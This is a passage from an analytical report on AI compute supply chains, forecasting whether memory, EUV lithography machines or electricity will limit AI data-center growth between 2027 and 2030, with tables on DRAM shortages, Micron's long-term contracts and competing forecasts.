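where ln is the natural logarithm. The table starts in October 2026. It applies SK hynix's roughly twofold gap to the whole industry and takes Micron's forecast of about 20 percent growth in DRAM output as the slower case for supply.

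| Need ÷ supply today | Yearly growth in supply | Yearly growth in need | Supply catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0% | Mid-2030 |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | Never |
| 2 | 40% | 0% | Late 2028 |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | Early 2031 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 20% | Mid-2029 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 0% | Early 2028 |

If output keeps growing at 20 percent a year, the shortage lasts until mid-2030 even if demand stops growing. A glut in 2028 would require demand to stop growing while supply grows twice as fast. The glut would come sooner if customers have inflated their orders, but falling prices would bring back buyers of phones and PCs, which would delay the glut.

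These figures support SK hynix's forecast unless AI spending falls sharply, in which case demand could halve in a year and close the gap without any new fabs. The new plants are weaker evidence for a glut than their cost suggests, because Samsung's Onyang plant, as Castellano acknowledges, adds no DRAM wafers.

### Moving the risk to customers

Suppliers hesitate to build mainly because demand might collapse, so customers can encourage them by taking on some of that risk. Micron signed its first five-year "strategic customer agreement" by March 2026. By June it had 16, according to Fortune (2026), including four with large cloud companies and nine with smaller automotive suppliers. The contracts run from 2026 to 2030 and are *take-or-pay*, meaning customers must pay for the agreed volume even if they don't want it. According to MarketBeat, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said they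 contain more specific commitments than the company's earlier long-term agreements.

The contracts guarantee at least $100 billion of revenue, according to S&P Global (2026). Customers initially backed them with about $18 billion of cash deposits and $4 billion of letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. By September, customers' commitments had risen to $32 billion.

Prices can still move, and Futurum Group describes pricing that resets to the market each quarter. According to Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript*, Micron's largest contracts generally cap the price of existing products at the market price in the second quarter of 2026 and set a minimum price. A company certain of a shortage through 2030 would have little reason to accept that cap. Micron gave up possible price increases for protection against a fall, which suggests it takes the risk of a glut seriously. It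 also had a lot to protect, since it expected a gross margin of about 86 percent in the following quarter.

Spread over five years, the $100 billion guarantee is $20 billion a year, a tenth of the $200 billion a year implied by Micron's revenue forecast for that quarter, so the contracts would not preserve today's profits in a slump. They would help pay for the fabs, because the $18 billion of deposits equals two-thirds of Micron's planned $27 billion capital budget for the year.

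In the earlier example, suppose customers put down a $10 billion deposit that the supplier keeps if demand collapses. Building immediately then earns an average of $7.5 billion instead of $2.5 billion. It is the better choice if a year's delay would cost the supplier more than $5 billion in the good case, down from $15 billion without the deposit. A guarantee like this can change the decision even if the supplier has plenty of cash.

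Some memory customers have gone further and offered to pay for production lines and lithography machines. Chipmakers did something similar in 2012, when Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to put about €1.4 billion into ASML's research, partly to speed up EUV, and bought shares in the company. The deals also gave ASML a sign that its customers wanted EUV machines, but chipmakers didn't use them in volume until around 2019.

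### More supply or a better place in the queue

Contracts add supply only if the supplier builds something it would otherwise have delayed or canceled. Many of the 2026 agreements end too soon to cover much output from new sites. If Micron had approved a new fab in June 2026 and built it as fast as SK hynix's first one at Yongin, it would have produced its first wafers in late 2029. A contract ending in 2030 would cover little more than a year of the fab's output, while production was still ramping up. Some of SK hynix's customers have asked for contracts of more than five years, which would cover more.

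Customers' cash is also less useful to memory makers than it once was. SK hynix earned 83.3 trillion won from operations in the third quarter of 2026, twice the minimum of 40 trillion won it planned to spend on capacity in the whole year. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though Ganglani reports that much of that comes from one-off gains on its stake in the memory maker Kioxia. But SK hynix can't easily buy clean-room space or EUV machines. A customer that pays for a machine may help a memory maker order it sooner, but ASML's 2027 output is nearly sold out, so another chipmaker may then have to wait longer.

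Spending plans give mixed evidence. Micron's capital budget in June was slightly below analysts' expectations, even though the company announced the contracts in the same results. By September it was planning to spend more, mostly on buildings. SK hynix's spending on capacity will rise by at least a third in 2026, far less than its revenue. It is hard to credit the contracts with much of either increase without knowing what the companies would have spent otherwise.

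Long-term contracts have a clearer effect on who gets served, because they leave less supply for customers without them. Suppose customers want 200 units and memory makers can supply 100, so everyone gets half of what they want. If some customers sign contracts for 50 units and receive all of them, the others want 150 but share the remaining 50, so they get only a third of what they want. SK hynix has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements, and Micron expects about half or more of its revenue to come from its new contracts.

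Early buyers can get a better price as well as a more reliable supply. Patel describes the same effect in the market for rented accelerators. More than 98 percent of CoreWeave's computing is on contracts longer than three years, so the company can raise prices mainly on new capacity, while customers who signed early keep the old price.

Long contracts could still make supply more elastic over several years by giving suppliers a clearer idea of how much to build. A customer that has to pay for everything it orders has less reason to order twice what it needs. But the contracts don't remove the risk of a glut. If AI demand fell, the cloud companies would have to pay for memory they didn't need, and might resell it to the phone and PC makers that Micron and SK hynix would then be relying on for sales.

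## Which input is likely to bind in which year

Memory is likely to limit AI computing in 2027, and probably still in 2028. Between 2028 and 2030 the limit should move to EUV machines if demand keeps growing at its present pace, because memory makers and TSMC both need them. Electricity will constrain some companies and regions throughout, and it could become the general limit in the United States if on-site generation stops growing. The forecast for 2027 is fairly firm because most of that year's supply is already under construction, but the forecast for 2030 is much less certain.

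### A decision made in December 2026

The dates in the table are based on the build times and queues in earlier sections, for a supplier or developer that decides in December 2026 to add capacity beyond its existing plans.

| Input | Earliest added output | Fastest substitute | Growth possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Early 2027, with strong credit | A guarantee or lease from a richer company | Depends on lenders, since free cash flow is nearly used up |
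| Data-center building | Spring 2028 | An existing building, by mid-2027 | Fast up to about 60 GW a year in the US, then limited by electricians |
| Packaging | About the end of 2027 | Other packaging companies | About 40% a year |
| Memory | Spring 2028 if the building already stands, late 2028 on a prepared site, 2030 on a new one | Wafers from ordinary DRAM | About 20% a year, more as new fabs fill up |
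| Leading-edge wafers | Late 2028 from an upgrade, 2029–2030 from a new fab in Taiwan | Wafers from phones and PCs | 20–25% a year once EUV machines are the limit |
| EUV machines | Late 2028 | Upgrades to installed machines | 20–25% a year in machines in use |
| On-site power | 2027 for fuel cells, 2028 for most engines, 2031 for large turbines | A resold turbine slot, in about two years | At least doubling each year, from 3 GW |
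| Grid connection | Late 2028 to 2030, or 2033 in Northern Virginia | On-site power or another site | Limited by spare capacity until new lines open |
| Transmission line | 2031–2034 | Spare capacity on existing lines | Slow |

Wafers may be a worse bottleneck in 2028 than transmission lines or large turbines, even though lines and turbines take longer to get. A developer who needs power by then can order engines or move to another state, but a chip designer who needs more wafers mostly has to take them from makers of phones and PCs, who have fewer left to give up each year.

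Capital should be sufficient for at least one more year of fast growth. Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, reports that Goldman Sachs expects the largest cloud companies to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, over 60 percent more than in 2026. This debt would pay for about 35 percent of their capital expenditure, which implies total capital expenditure of $1.2 trillion.

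### What is fixed for 2027

New orders can add little supply in 2027 beyond fuel cells, converted buildings and wafers taken from other uses. The binding input will therefore be the one whose supply falls furthest short of existing plans.

*Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that builders will add about 50 GW of data centers worldwide in 2027. It counts more than 24 GW at just 40 campuses at an advanced stage of construction, most with cooling and electrical equipment already in place outside. The investor Brad Gerstner expects only about 25 GW in total. He would be right only if those 40 campuses supplied nearly all the new capacity, but hundreds of other sites are also well advanced. Even allowing for SemiAnalysis's interest in its own data, 25 GW looks too low.

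The difference matters because the supply of chips falls between the two forecasts. If AI gets 86 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers and output stays at about 150,000 a month, those wafers will make 28 GW of accelerators. Older processes and new TSMC capacity will add more. If builders finish only 25 GW, there will be too few buildings for the chips, but if they finish 50 GW, there will probably be too few chips to fill the buildings. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues themselves think memory and processors could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028.

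Memory looks scarcer than processors. SK hynix can supply less than half of what its customers want, while a rough estimate from Creative Strategies implies leading-edge fabs can meet 83 to 91 percent of demand. Inflated orders would explain only part of that difference.

Some companies will still be short of buildings or power. The investor Tunguz quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying in October 2025 that the company might have chips in stock that it couldn't plug in. A year later Microsoft cut its spending plan because outside data centers were late.

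### What can still change for 2028

Orders placed in the next few months can still add packaging lines, engines and buildings for 2028, but they can add memory only where a building already exists.

To see whether that is enough, one needs an estimate of how fast the need will grow. According to You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chips also do more per watt each year, by a factor of 1.28 on the long-run trend that Epoch AI used in an August 2024 study of the limits to scaling. The need in gigawatts therefore grows by a factor of

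2.5 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 2 a year

The projection starts at 20 GW of new AI chips in 2026 and rises to 40 GW in 2027 and 80 GW in 2028. The starting figure is probably low, because the United States alone was due to add roughly that much. With a higher starting figure, every limit would be reached sooner.

At Patel's 170,000 memory wafers per gigawatt, going from 40 to 80 GW takes another 6.8 million wafers a year, the full output of nearly six fabs the size of SK hynix's M15X. Only four new memory fabs are due to produce their first wafers between mid-2027 and the end of 2028 (SK hynix at Yongin, Micron in Idaho and Tongluo, Samsung at Pyeongtaek), and all four will still be ramping up.

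Falling phone sales can't free enough memory to fill the gap. Patel expects phone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. Suppose sales fall by 250 million in 2027 and each phone not made would have held 6 gigabytes. That frees 1.5 billion gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, or 0.5 billion gigabytes of HBM if making one gigabyte of HBM means giving up three of ordinary DRAM. If each accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM and uses an assumed 2 kilowatts, that is enough memory for about 3.5 GW of accelerators. PCs and other devices would free more, but a gap of tens of gigawatts would remain, so memory probably still binds in 2028 unless demand slows.

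### What is open for 2030

A new memory fab on a new site, another TSMC fab in Taiwan, and most grid connections outside the slowest regions could be operating by 2030, but companies would have to approve many of these projects in 2027. A memory fab that takes 3.3 years to produce its first wafers has to start by mid-2027 to contribute in 2030.

ASML's decisions have the widest effect. The table compares the need for AI chips with the most that EUV machines could print, assuming 3.5 machines per gigawatt. It uses ASML's July 2026 plans up to 2028 and a constant 110 machines a year after that.

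| Year | Need if it doubles each year | Need if it grows 50% a year | EUV limit, all machines on AI | EUV limit, half on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40 GW | 30 GW | 109 GW | 55 GW |
| 2028 | 80 GW | 45 GW | 137 GW | 69 GW |
| 2029 | 160 GW | 68 GW | 169 GW | 84 GW |
| 2030 | 320 GW | 101 GW | 200 GW | 100 GW |

If the need doubles each year, it passes the limit in 2028 with half the machines used for AI, and in 2030 with all of them. AI used about a quarter of the machines in 2026, so even half would mean a large shift away from phones and PCs.

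A chipmaker can't use an EUV machine without a clean room, so new memory fabs could remain the tighter limit for a while. Patel expects the main constraint on chip production to be clean rooms in 2026 and 2027 and machines later.

### Four forecasts and their assumptions

Forecasters have disagreed about whether power or chips will run short first. In August 2024, Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on the largest training run possible in 2030, followed by chip manufacturing. CSIS wrote in 2025 that electricity was the most acute limit on American computing. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues expected neither power nor chips to stop growth at current rates before 2030. A month later, Patel expected chips to be the limit, with EUV machines the bottleneck by 2028 or 2029.

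| Forecast | Lead times assumed | Substitutes assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 3–5 years to expand power rapidly, about 10 for transmission lines | Several sites share one training run |
| CSIS | 2030 or later for a new gas plant, up to 7 years for a connection in Virginia | Rented generators, delayed coal closures, nuclear restarts |
| Bengio and colleagues | 3–5 years for a fab | One company takes a larger share of the world's chips |
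| Patel | 2–3 years for a fab, under 1 for a data center | Engines, fuel cells, batteries and spare grid capacity for power, but nothing for EUV machines |

Two of these forecasts concern the largest training run, which needs far less than the whole industry. Epoch AI estimated that such a run would need about 6 GW of power in 2030, and Bengio and colleagues estimated 4 to 16 GW. Their chip estimates also match Epoch AI's, including the range of 10 to 40 percent for one company's share of the world's AI chips, so their forecast does not independently support the earlier study.

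Their assumption about market share is reasonable for a single company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled each year, so OpenAI's share rose by about a third a year. At that rate, a company would take almost five years to go from 10 to 40 percent, but three companies can't all reach 40 percent. Bengio and colleagues could be right that the largest training runs will keep growing even if Patel is right that the industry as a whole will run short of chips.

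Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the power supply has turned out much too low. It assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts had forecast, so it projected that American AI data centers would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030. Patel expected 20 GW of new American capacity in 2026 alone. On-site plants power only about 3 GW of computing, so they explain little of the difference. The existing grid evidently had room for most of the extra sites.

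The study underestimated how many chips AI could get for a similar reason. It assumed that data-center GPUs would take about 20 percent of leading-edge wafers, and its main estimate left out the possibility that Nvidia would outbid phone makers for them. AI now takes just under 60 percent of 3-nanometer output. Spare capacity delayed both shortages, and less of it is left for the next few years.

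CSIS and Patel disagree about power more directly. CSIS had good evidence for its view in 2025, when cloud companies owned chips they couldn't power. It cited SemiAnalysis data showing that over 80 GW of American data centers could open by 2030. SemiAnalysis now expects about 235 GW between 2026 and 2030, so developers have found, or believe they will find, much more power than CSIS thought likely.

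Delaying coal plant closures, one of CSIS's substitutes, could help a good deal. When a coal plant closes, utilities have to replace it before they can serve new customers, so each delay leaves a new power plant free to supply data centers. In 2023 planners expected 70 to 100 GW of coal plants to close by 2035. CSIS warns that delays only postpone the problem, since 70 percent of the coal fleet is at least 40 years old.

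Patel's case for power rests on electricity being a small share of the cost of computing. If power cost twice as much, an H100 would cost about $1.50 an hour to run instead of $1.40. Patel expects about half of the new capacity at the end of the decade to have its own power, which would be 42 GW of the 84 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2030. If on-site capacity doubled each year from 3 GW, it would grow by only 24 GW in 2030, from 24 to 48 GW. To add 42 GW that year, it would have to grow about 2.2-fold each year, slightly faster than the doubling SemiAnalysis treats as a minimum.

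Some of Patel's figures were optimistic. In March Patel spoke of hundreds of gigawatts of on-site orders, but in September SemiAnalysis counted 75 GW of firm orders. Abilene's first building took 16 months, longer than Patel's figure of under a year. Patel's estimate of two to three years for a fab matches TSMC's.

Power is still the limit in several newer forecasts, including one from the research firm Gartner described in *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026). A Goldman banker cited by Mills said much the same, giving a median of five years from grid application to operation, but that figure is for power plants, not data centers. Goldman's count of 86 projects that developers canceled or seriously delayed between January and October 2026 is better evidence. Local opposition was involved in 76 of them, and neither more money nor faster delivery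 of generators removes that obstacle.

Goldman Sachs Alternatives, the bank's investment arm, argues that chip designers, memory makers and fabs collect roughly 90 percent of AI profits but are not among the physical bottlenecks (Fortune, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with memory makers filling half their orders. We would also expect companies to earn very high profits when their products are in short supply.

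### How well lead times explain past shortages

Memory fits the lead-time argument well, though more than a third of the delay came before construction began. Patel says it was clear by 2024 that models that reason at length would need much more memory. Prices took about a year to respond, memory makers took another three to six months to start building, and the fabs take about two years to build. The table of December 2026 decisions leaves out the time before construction because it assumes the supplier has already decided to build.

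Packaging is a harder case, because TSMC can add lines in roughly a year. Epoch AI's 2024 study reports that TSMC planned to increase CoWoS capacity from 14,000–15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 to 33,000–35,000 by the end of 2024. Capacity was still tight in early 2025, because AI demand had started from such a small base that more than doubling output in a year was too slow to keep up. The shortage eased quickly, as the argument predicts, but someone ranking inputs by expansion time would not have expected packaging to run short first.

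Transmission lines take the longest to build of any input, but most projects found other power, so the lines have held back only some of them, including Meta's Hyperion campus. Leading-edge wafers were also easier to get in 2024 and 2025 than the build time of a fab would suggest, because AI companies could get wafers that would otherwise have gone to phone chips.

Lead times have therefore been a better guide to how long a shortage lasts than to which shortage comes first. The order also depended on how much supply AI companies could take from other buyers and how suddenly their demand grew.

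### If demand growth halves

If the need grows 50 percent a year instead of doubling, it would reach the EUV limit in 2030 with half the machines working on AI, or around 2033 with all of them. The need would grow by only 15 GW between 2027 and 2028, which takes the memory output of about two fabs like M15X. The four new fabs could supply much of that once they ramp up, so the memory shortage would probably ease around 2029.

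Power would not become a much larger problem in this case. SemiAnalysis forecasts that American data centers will grow only about 41 percent a year, from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. With demand growing at about the same pace as buildings, no single input would be the main constraint, and local delays would matter more.

There was little sign of such a slowdown in 2026. In May, Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. In November, Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply.

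### If on-site power stalls

Local opposition, air permits or a shortage of gas could keep on-site generation near its present 3 GW. The grid would then have to supply the power for almost all American growth. Its spare capacity outside peak hours, 76 GW by a Duke University estimate, would run out around the end of 2028, or early that year if full local lines and customer contracts made half of it unusable.

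New gas plants would delay the power limit by less than a year. CSIS cites official data showing nearly 30 GW of new gas plants by 2030 and a broader survey that found more than 70 GW. Grid planners would count 78 percent of that capacity, or 23 to 55 GW, toward meeting demand, while American data centers are due to add about 59 GW in 2029 alone. Power would then become the main limit on AI scaling in the United States in 2028 or 2029. That would be before EUV machines become the limit, if chipmakers can use most of those machines for AI.

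The effect on the world would be smaller. Patel says that over 70 percent of AI data centers are in the United States, but that Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India are building much faster than before. Chips that can't get power in Virginia could go to those countries if export rules allow it.

### If each EUV machine makes more chips

If output per machine rises by a factor m, the limit moves back by

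ln(m) ÷ ln(G ÷ F) years

where G is the yearly growth factor of the need and F that of the machines in use, about 1.22 in the table. Doubling the output per machine delays the limit by 1.4 years if the need doubles each year, and by 3.4 years if it grows 50 percent.

Faster machines could provide part of that gain. 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells vertically so that each EUV exposure makes far more memory, could provide another part. Patel expects it at the end of the decade or early in the next, and says memory makers will have to replace much of the equipment in their fabs to produce it. It could therefore ease the EUV limit after 2030 but is unlikely to help much before then.

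Companies can also get more from each chip by running it at higher power. In Patel's example, doubling the power per square millimeter of silicon might raise performance by only 20 percent and would need more elaborate cooling. An AI company short of chips might accept that to save wafers, but the extra electricity use could turn a chip shortage into a power shortage.

Better software and system design reduce the need for every input. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold. If demand for agents were fixed, these gains would postpone all the shortages without changing their order. But cheaper agents attract more use, and Sevilla's finding suggests that use has grown faster than the savings.

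### Observations that would tell the cases apart

Either weak demand or a shortage of some input could slow growth in chip sales. Falling rental prices for accelerators would suggest weak demand, while rising prices would suggest a shortage.

| Case | What to look for in 2027 and 2028 |
|---|---|
| Memory binds | Powered halls wait for servers, and HBM prices keep rising |
| EUV machines bind | Finished clean rooms wait for machines, and chipmakers compete for 2029–2030 deliveries |
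| Power binds | Accelerators pile up in storage, and resold turbine slots get more expensive |
| Demand slows | Rental prices fall, and customers try to resell memory they have reserved |
| Output per machine rises faster | Wafer output grows much faster than the number of EUV machines |

*The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) describes a similar approach from the energy-data firm Enverus, which recommends checking five signals every quarter, including EUV orders and packaging plant utilization. Utilization can be misleading, because a memory shortage could leave packaging plants partly idle even during a boom.

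If on-site power keeps doubling each year, it should run about 6 GW of computing by the end of 2027 and 12 GW by the end of 2028. A power shortage in 2028 or 2029 would be much more likely if on-site power runs only about 4 GW at the end of 2027 and air permits and pipelines are still causing delays.

If many of the campuses due in 2027 are complete but not running at the end of that year, their owners' accounts should also help show whether they are waiting for electricity or servers. Most would be waiting for servers under Patel's forecast, and for electricity under Goldman's.
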